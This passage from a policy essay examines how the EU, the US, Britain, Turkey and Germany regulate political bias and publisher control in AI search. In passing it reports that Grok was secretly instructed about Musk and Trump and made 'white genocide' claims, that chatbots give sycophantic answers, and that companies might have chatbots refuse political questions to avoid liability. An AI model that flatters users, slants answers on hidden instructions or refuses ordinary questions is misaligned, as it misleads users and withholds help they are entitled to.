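A more troubling objection is that the duties put pressure on lawful speech. A slanted political answer is usually legal, but a company that could lose 6 per cent of its turnover for mishandling a vague risk has a reason to avoid contentious subjects, and the easiest way is to stop answering political questions. AlgorithmWatch noticed that AI Overviews on politics had become less common around the time it complained about them. It thought its complaint might be the reason but allowed for others. It may have welcomed the change, since it had criticised overviews for errors such as naming Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, but people who had found accurate overviews useful lost some of that help.

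The DSA has safeguards against this. Under Recital 86, companies should avoid unnecessary restrictions and give particular consideration to freedom of expression. Google cites the recital to defend keeping lawful but objectionable pages in its results. Companies must also assess risks to freedom of expression, so they would have to justify a blanket refusal to discuss politics. Even so, a company may reasonably expect more trouble for giving a bad answer than for giving none.

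Compliance is also expensive. *Searching for Answers* cites estimates from $150 million to €260 million a year for a large platform. The user threshold spares small companies this cost, but it exempts smaller AI search engines from the strictest duties no matter how slanted their answers are.

*Searching for Answers* supports the designation but raises concerns about who enforces it. The Commission is a political body, and the American government is pressing it to treat American companies leniently. It could also be tempted to pressure those companies for its own purposes. This matters more for AI search than for counterfeit goods, because people ask search engines about the Commission itself.

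## United States neutrality rules for government purchases, and the limits set by free speech law

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so search companies there have no general duty to check their answers for bias. The federal government instead requires neutrality in the AI it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market, but was obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas.

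The order doesn't apply to the public versions of ChatGPT or Google Search. It could still affect them, because a company may find it easier to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government.

### What the order and the memorandum require

Agencies may buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

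The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The order left the details to the White House budget office. Its director set them out on 11 December in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). An agency must ask every vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy; a "card" that summarises the model, the system or its data; guidance for users; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

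This minimum reveals little about bias. The card for xAI's Grok 4.1, for example, doesn't contain the word "bias" (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*).

Agencies may ask for much more, and Vought suggests they might do so for systems the public will use. They can request the system prompt, the types of output that moderation filters block, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. They can also ask for the methods and results of bias tests, such as comparisons of answers to opposing political prompts, and for features that make a model cite its sources. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding a model's weights.

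The system prompt would be one of the more useful of these. It would have revealed Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, but not Grok's later searches for Musk's posts.

Vought told agencies to make the relevant disclosures a condition of eligibility and payment, so they could end a contract if the vendor refused to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor first gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays to remove the system.

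Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, which must include a way for their staff to report violations. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, but the order has no end date. The order also gives nobody a right to sue, including citizens who get slanted answers from an agency's chatbot.

### How agencies have applied the rule

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, contains a contract clause that is stricter than the order. A system's default responses must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for systematic bias, normally check again every year, and correct any material bias at its own expense.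 If it doesn't do so in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or pursue termination.

The letter leaves out the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. Much of the department's research is therefore exempt for now.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, first proposed strict terms and then relaxed them. Its first draft, in March 2026, allowed the government to test a system for bias without disclosing its test methods and to terminate the contract if the system failed the principles, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). A revised draft in June drew more than 75 comments. In one, a coalition of contractors objected that companies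 that only supply someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and most references to the principles (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It has seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias. Its liability for the cost of removing a system is capped at a quarter of the affected order's value, so the cap on a $2 million order would be $500,000.

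The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The Pentagon kept the original language. On 20 October, it gave its buyers templates for enforcing the principles and reminded them that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Its units may adapt the wording to each purchase. A company that sells one model to several agencies may therefore have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

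There is little sign of enforcement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had imposed none. A coalition including her own organisation had complained that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. The administration continued to expand its use of Grok. Will's and Harper's October reports on the new terms mention no vendor that had lost a contract or a payment.

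Older contracts may partly explain this. Agencies need to add the principles to an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", and can wait until they are about to extend it. Hickok notes that xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, three months before the memorandum, so the contract's original term runs until about March 2027.

### Which forms of bias the rule misses

The order's ban on partisan judgments has three large gaps. It doesn't cover judgments that are unintentional, that the user prompted, or that the user can readily see. The table compares the ban with the Energy Department's clause, based on one reading of each.

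| Cause of a slanted answer | Executive order | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to favour a party | Barred | Barred |
| The same instruction in a published prompt | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Unintended slant from training data | Outside the ban | Covered if systematic |
| Slanted documents from the retriever | Covered only if someone chose them for their slant | Covered if systematic |
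| User's one-sided question | Probably allowed | Allowed if the user explicitly asks for one perspective |
| Preference for advertisers' products | Covered only if the answer is untruthful | Covered only if the answer is inaccurate |

The first gap is probably the most important for AI search. Chatbots rarely recommended the Dutch Christian Democrats even to voters who shared all their views, but nobody has shown that a developer intended this. A vendor whose chatbot had the same fault could truthfully say that it had encoded no partisan judgment.

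The exception for visible judgments is easier to defend because it lets a company sell an openly conservative or progressive assistant, as long as buyers can find out what they are getting. But a published system prompt is "readily accessible" only in a limited sense if hardly any users read it, and people who recognise a slant may still be influenced by it.

Truth-seeking fills some of the gaps. It doesn't depend on intent, and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty addresses false confidence directly.

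The rule is less clear about retrieval. The order defines a language model without mentioning the documents it receives. GSA's June draft did cover "retrieval mechanisms" and "knowledge bases", but the Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to remove both terms. It was concerned that the clause would cover ordinary search software unrelated to generating text. That concern is reasonable for a database that an agency happens to connect to a chatbot. But a neutrality rule for AI search that covered only the generator would leave out the retriever.

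### When truth and neutrality conflict

The Energy Department's clause, read literally, forbids a truthful answer about the cause of recent global warming, because that answer puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage. The order itself avoids this conflict because it bars only manipulating answers in favour of a dogma, and reporting the evidence isn't manipulation.

The order's definition of DEI creates a bigger problem. It includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which would be a fault under any standard of accuracy, but it also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a user asks why two groups earn different wages, an accurate survey of the research would have to mention studies of discrimination, along with explanations based on education, occupation and hours. A cautious vendor might train its model to leave discrimination out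 unless the user asked about it. The neutrality rule would then make the answer less complete and arguably less truthful.

The Business Software Alliance describes a different contradiction, in which GSA's draft required contractors to detect and reduce bias but the neutrality principle seemed to stop them from filtering outputs. This objection is less convincing, since a company can correct a slant without encoding a partisan judgment, and Vought's memorandum expects vendors to have filters. The alliance's stronger objection is that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague for engineers to implement.

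### The case for the rule, and the charge that it takes a side

Supporters of the rules can point to real failures. Trump's order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders because its developers had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Whatever one thinks of diversity as a goal, people who ask for a picture of the founders usually want to see what they looked like. A government that uses AI to write reports or answer questions from the public has good reason to reject a model with that fault.

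The method is also fairly restrained, since the order mostly requires disclosure, lets vendors choose how to comply, and gives them time to correct problems. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the memorandum reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts than like the politically charged order behind it. Even some critics accept the aim. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

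Critics reply that the order is partisan. It names only one ideology, and all three of its examples involve models that went too far in the same political direction. Axios reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. If a later president kept the order but replaced "such as DEI" with "such as nationalism", many of its current supporters would probably call the new version biased, although the principle would be the same.

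The charge is harder to sustain against the later documents, because Vought's memorandum repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and the Energy Department's clause protects all parties and viewpoints. But those documents still implement the order, and officials know which ideology the president had in mind. The administration's tolerance of Grok suggests that it worries less about right-wing slants, though the complaint came from campaigners and no published test compares Grok with the other models that agencies use.

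The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), and three other groups warned that undefined principles would let officials decide which models comply and use that power to press developers to change their models to suit an administration. GSA's final clause reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The government may still suspend a model at any time and test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that McSherry said could mean very different things to different people.

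Secret tests increase that discretion. The Business Software Alliance wants GSA to rely on published benchmarks, so that companies know what standard they have to meet. But developers could train their models to pass a published test. GSA could address both concerns by publishing the baseline and the scoring rules but keeping the questions secret until after the test.

### Why a rule for everyone would be harder

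When the government buys a service, it can specify what it wants, but free speech law limits the conditions it can attach. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a funding condition to dictate what groups said outside the programme it was paying for. An agency can therefore demand a neutral assistant for its own staff, but a demand that the vendor also change its public product would be much harder to defend in court.

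A law requiring every AI search engine to be neutral would directly raise a First Amendment question. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The law was meant to give readers both sides, but the court held that editors had the right to choose what to print.

*Zhang v. Baidu* (2014) applied that reasoning to search. A group of New York writers and video producers sued the Chinese company Baidu for leaving their work on China's democracy movement out of its American search results. The federal judge, Jesse Furman, accepted for the sake of argument that Baidu had done so for political reasons, but he dismissed the case because selecting and ranking political material was an editorial judgment that a court could not penalise. The ruling thus protected one of the plainest forms of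 what Phillips-Brown calls overriding. Because it came from a trial court, it doesn't bind other courts.

The Supreme Court came closer to a general rule in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms express themselves when they curate their main feeds, and that a state may not interfere to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Justice Samuel Alito considered these comments non-binding. If lower courts follow Kagan, they would probably strike down a law requiring AI search to give each party equal space.

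Disclosure rules are easier to justify, but courts may still block them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An American version of the DSA's risk assessments, in which companies must examine their effects on civic discourse, could face the same First Amendment objection.

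### Is an AI answer speech?

It is unclear how far these rulings extend to text that no person wrote. An AI-written answer looks more like a newspaper article than Baidu's list of links did, and the company shapes it through training, instructions and the choice of sources. But nobody at the company chose the exact words or even knew the question had been asked. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that left its decisions to an AI model would still be making its own expressive choice.

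In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. That argument may matter more for AI search, because people have a right to seek out one-sided information, and a neutrality law would restrict what they could find.

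A bias has a stronger claim to free speech protection when it more directly reflects a human decision. A secret instruction to favour one party resembles an editorial policy, whereas an unnoticed slant in the training data is more like a product defect. Lawmakers may therefore have more freedom to regulate accidental bias, which Trump's order mostly ignores, than the deliberate bias it targets. However, free speech law does not generally protect commercial deception, so an instruction that contradicts a company's public promises has a weaker claim.

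Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It covers an ordinary search engine's links and snippets. It doesn't cover content that the service helped to create, which may include the new sentences an AI search engine writes. At a hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written content would fall outside the law's protection, but the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the scope of Section 230.

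A search company could reply that a summary which closely follows its sources is still other people's information. That argument is plausible for a quoted sentence but much less plausible for a conclusion drawn from six pages. It is also hard to reconcile with the free speech defence. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect them. Other courts may not agree, but a company that calls its answers its own expression in one case will find it harder to argue in a later case that they are other people's information.

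Losing Section 230 immunity would expose companies mainly to claims about false statements. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A voter who got an accurate but one-sided account of a party's policies would still have no such claim.

### Action by the states

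In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used consumer protection law to investigate chatbots' political answers. Several chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and could lose their federal immunity as neutral publishers.

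Both parts of this argument are weak. Section 230 does not require neutrality, and a ranking of presidents is largely an opinion, so Bailey had no obvious baseline except his own. Asking a few chatbots one question is also poor evidence of systematic bias. Still, a company that receives such a demand has to pay lawyers to answer it, and may decide it is cheaper to have its chatbot refuse to discuss presidents.

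In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They were mainly concerned about harm to children and vulnerable adults, but they also objected to chatbots telling users what they want to hear. Unlike Bailey's ranking, that behavior can be tested without deciding which party is right.

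## Rules on fair ranking and on publishers' control of their content

Competition and media law can affect bias at an earlier stage than rules about what a model writes, because they influence which pages an answer can draw on and whether a search company may favour its own services. If the newspapers that investigated a water company have withdrawn their articles from AI search, an answer about that company may rely on its press releases, even if the model is even-handed.

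Most websites depend on Google for visitors, so few can realistically block its main crawler, Googlebot. But Googlebot also collects the pages that AI Overviews draw on. Until 2026, publishers could not withhold their articles from the overviews alone.

### Leaving AI answers but staying in search

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was the first regulator to order Google to change this. In October 2025, it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on Google alone. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, requires Google to let any website, not only a news site, keep its content out of Google's generative AI. The CMA's summary of the rule, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), gives Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let publishers withdraw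 single pages.

The opt-out covers grounding and training, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task). Google doesn't have to remove what its models learned before a publisher opted out, so a newspaper that opts out may still influence answers that no longer cite it.

Google started testing an AI search opt-out for website owners on the day of the order. InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) reports that sites using the opt-out get no visits from AI features, but that Google says opting out is not a ranking signal. Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026) reports that the British rule covers only answers shown to users in the UK, but that Google plans to offer the opt-out worldwide.

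The order forbids Google to punish publishers for opting out, for example by ranking them lower. A site's rank could still fall without any punishment. The CMA's January 2026 consultation paper, *Publisher conduct requirement*, says that a site outside AI Overviews has fewer chances to attract clicks, which may lower its rank. Google also argued that opting out of fine-tuning could make Google worse at judging a page's relevance, because it uses some of the same models for ranking. Guardian Media Group replied that publishers could be left without a meaningful choice if opting out affected their ranking. The CMA thinks Google can reduce this risk, but a publisher whose rank dropped after it opted out would find it hard to prove why.

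Google must also take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), explains why the CMA dropped an earlier draft's reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had objected that these sources are hard to identify and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant links. Users should get better links but still won't know which source shaped the answer.

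The rule requires Google to tell each publisher how often its content appears in AI features and how often people click on it. This will make it easier for a publisher to notice when AI search has stopped using its work. The figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, although publishers wanted separate figures for each.

Many publishers, including the BBC, would have preferred Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI. They could then have blocked the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to obey a setting. Google estimated that running separate crawlers would cost more than £150 million a year. The CMA judged that they would work no better, since someone would still have to check that Google didn't pass pages between the two systems.

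That is a good argument for outside checks, but the CMA also dropped its plan for an initial independent audit, which would have tested whether withdrawn pages still appeared in answers. The CMA will rely on Google's compliance reports and can commission an outside review if it has concerns. Publishers can run a crude test themselves by withdrawing a page that contains a fact found nowhere else and asking Google about that fact.

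### Whether publishers can afford to leave

Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to opt out in practice. The click rates that Agarwal and Sen measured show why. Suppose a newspaper gets 1,000 visits a day from searches with an overview, about 8 per cent of them through the overview's citations. If it leaves alone and Google fills the gap with other sources, it keeps

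1,000 × (1 − 0.08) = 920 visits

If every publisher left and the overviews disappeared, it would get

1,000 × (0.62 / 0.37) ≈ 1,680 visits

Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay, although all would gain if they left together. The figures are only illustrative, because they come from American desktop users and average across all kinds of websites. But they suggest that few publishers will leave on their own unless they get something in return.

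Publishers want the CMA to set fair terms for payment. The CMA has so far declined, saying the opt-out will strengthen publishers' bargaining position and that it will bring forward further measures if needed. Google disputes that AI features harm publishers (VideoWeek, 2026). It also objected to letting publishers opt out of training separately from grounding outside search. It said this would let them "free-ride" by getting visits from products they had refused to help build. The CMA didn't require Google to offer these separate opt-outs.

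### The duty to rank fairly

A second British order governs how Google may rank the sites that remain. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1)* of 17 June requires "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" for both ordinary results and those within AI features. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises or has another commercial deal with it, has opted out of AI features, or has exercised its legal rights against the company. Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as their competitors, which was the issue in the Foundem dispute.

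Some respondents asked the CMA to define "objective". The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the decision behind the order, that the plain meaning was clear enough. Phillips-Brown's argument suggests otherwise, since relevance alone doesn't determine how much weight each of its dimensions should get. But the CMA can still enforce the list of forbidden factors, because an engine that promotes advertisers breaks the rule whatever the right weighting is.

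Applying the same criteria to every site can still produce unequal results. If Google decided that videos answer practical questions best and ranked all sites accordingly, YouTube would gain the most. Grossman and colleagues found YouTube more often in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, and this rule would not forbid that if the preference for video were genuine. Google may also depart from equal treatment for up to six months while it works out where to place a new feature on the page.

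The order has a larger gap for political bias, because its list of forbidden factors doesn't include a publisher's political views. A newspaper that suspected this bias would have to rely on the general words "objective" and "non-discriminatory". The order also refers to the ranking and presentation of search results, which seems to cover the links in an AI answer better than its sentences. A generator could therefore summarise fairly ranked sources in a one-sided way without clearly breaking the rule.

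Google must give 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can prepare for, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers report harm within 30 business days of a change, Google must send the details to the CMA. Publishers can also ask Google to reconsider a penalty that its staff imposed manually, and those removed from the index this way can use a separate dispute process. These procedures provide some of the notice and review that publishers lack when an AI system leaves them out, but they won't help a site that an algorithm has dropped without notice.

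Google (2026) says that it does not give its own products special treatment and that the CMA's reviews found no direct evidence of such treatment. It also warns that some proposals from other companies would expose its systems to manipulation. This warning closely resembles Granka's objection to full disclosure, and it is weaker when only a regulator sees the details.

### Turkey and the European Union

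Turkey's competition authority has gone further than Britain on payment, but only for news publishers. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes an interim order of 8 October 2026 that applies while the authority investigates Google. Google must let news publishers refuse AI use of their content without losing visibility elsewhere, must not discriminate between them, and must reflect the economic value of their content. The announcement set no deadline or technical method, so it is unclear what Google has to change or how much it would have to pay.

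The European Commission opened an antitrust case in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI answers without paying them fairly or letting them opt out and stay in search. Fines could reach 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue. Five French publishing groups announced a complaint on 29 October 2026, three months after AI Overviews launched in France. They argue that they depend on Google for readers, while Google uses their articles in AI answers that replace visits to their sites. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how much harm they have documented (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

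Antitrust cases are slow because the Commission has to prove abuse after the fact. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services above similar ones from other companies. How this applies to AI Overviews depends on whether an overview is a separate service. If it is, placing it above links to other sites looks like self-preferencing. If it is only a new way of showing search results, Google can argue that there is no second service to favour. The British order avoids much of this argument because it expressly covers how Google ranks ordinary results relative to its AI features.

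Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with competing search engines on fair terms. This addresses an advantage that Pasquale described, which is that an established engine improves with every search it handles. More good search engines would give users more chances to compare answers. But people mostly click what Google has ranked highly, so a rival that trained on those clicks could learn Google's ranking preferences as well as users' own preferences.

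### Germany's protection for journalism

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, applies to "media intermediaries" such as search engines and social networks with at least a million monthly users in Germany. Section 94 bars those with especially strong influence over the visibility of journalistic content from discriminating against it. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published criteria without good reason, or if its criteria systematically and unfairly hinder some publishers.

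The first of these tests resembles Grimmelmann's adviser theory, since it compares a company's conduct with its own stated standards. The second goes further and could cover unintended bias, such as a retriever that consistently missed regional newspapers. However, the affected publisher normally has to make the complaint, and a small newspaper may not know that AI search has been leaving it out.

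The treaty's definition of an intermediary doesn't clearly cover AI search. An intermediary selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into a single offering of its own. A search engine that lists links clearly meets that definition, but Google could argue that a written answer does combine the material. Regulators could reply that the overview is one part of a search engine that still mostly presents other people's pages. If Google's argument succeeded, a company could escape a duty towards journalists by using their work more heavily.

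A Munich court has already ruled on a similar box under German competition law. In February 2021, it barred Google and the health ministry from an arrangement that placed the ministry's health portal prominently above other results, after the publisher of NetDoktor, a competing health site, sued. The arrangement made it harder for users to find independent journalism on the same subject, though the ministry's information may well have been accurate.

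### When reliable publishers leave

Giving publishers control could make answers worse. Say a retriever finds ten pages about a hospital scandal, six from newspapers that investigated it and four from the hospital, its contractors and a lobby group. If four of the newspapers opt out, the newspapers' share of the available pages falls from 60 per cent to

2 / (2 + 4) ≈ 33 per cent

Nobody has ranked anything unfairly, but the answer now has twice as many interested sources as independent ones.

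The risk is greater because some publishers have more reason to leave than others. Newspapers sell their articles or the advertising beside them, so they have a reason to withhold the articles from AI search, while companies, parties and propaganda networks want it to repeat their claims and so have a strong reason to stay. The Pravda network would gain from any data voids that departing newspapers left.

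In its consultation, the CMA recognised that opt-outs could lower the quality of answers but considered the risk small. It argued that Google's index is so large that Google can usually find a substitute. This is convincing for a question such as the boiling point of ethanol, which thousands of pages answer, but much less so for a local investigation that only one newspaper carried out. The CMA withheld some of its supporting evidence from publication, so outsiders can't fully assess its conclusion.

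There is little direct evidence on how blocking affects answers. Grossman and colleagues found that sites that block Google's AI crawler appear less often in AI Overviews, but these sites may differ from others in ways that also affect their rank. Researchers could test this better by asking the same questions before and after a group of publishers opted out, then checking which sources replaced them and whether the answers became less accurate. The British opt-out switch makes this possible, especially if Google releases the dates and numbers of opt-outs by type of site.

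The CMA's other reassurance is that Google could pay important publishers to stay. This would protect the quality of answers but could create a new source bias. OpenAI already has licensing deals with large publishers such as Axel Springer, News Corp and the Financial Times. If AI companies pay national newspapers but not local ones, and the local ones withdraw, answers will increasingly reflect what national newspapers choose to cover. The British ban on counting commercial deals in rankings, which applies only to Google, wouldn't prevent this, because the licensed newspapers would gain from their competitors' absence, not from a higher ranking.

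Turkey's authority is investigating whether Google has treated news publishers differently when selecting or licensing their work. Deals can also limit publishers' new right to opt out. Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that publishers with new Google deals can't opt out of AI indexing. A newspaper may reasonably accept that for payment, but it couldn't then withdraw its work if Google's answers began to misrepresent it.
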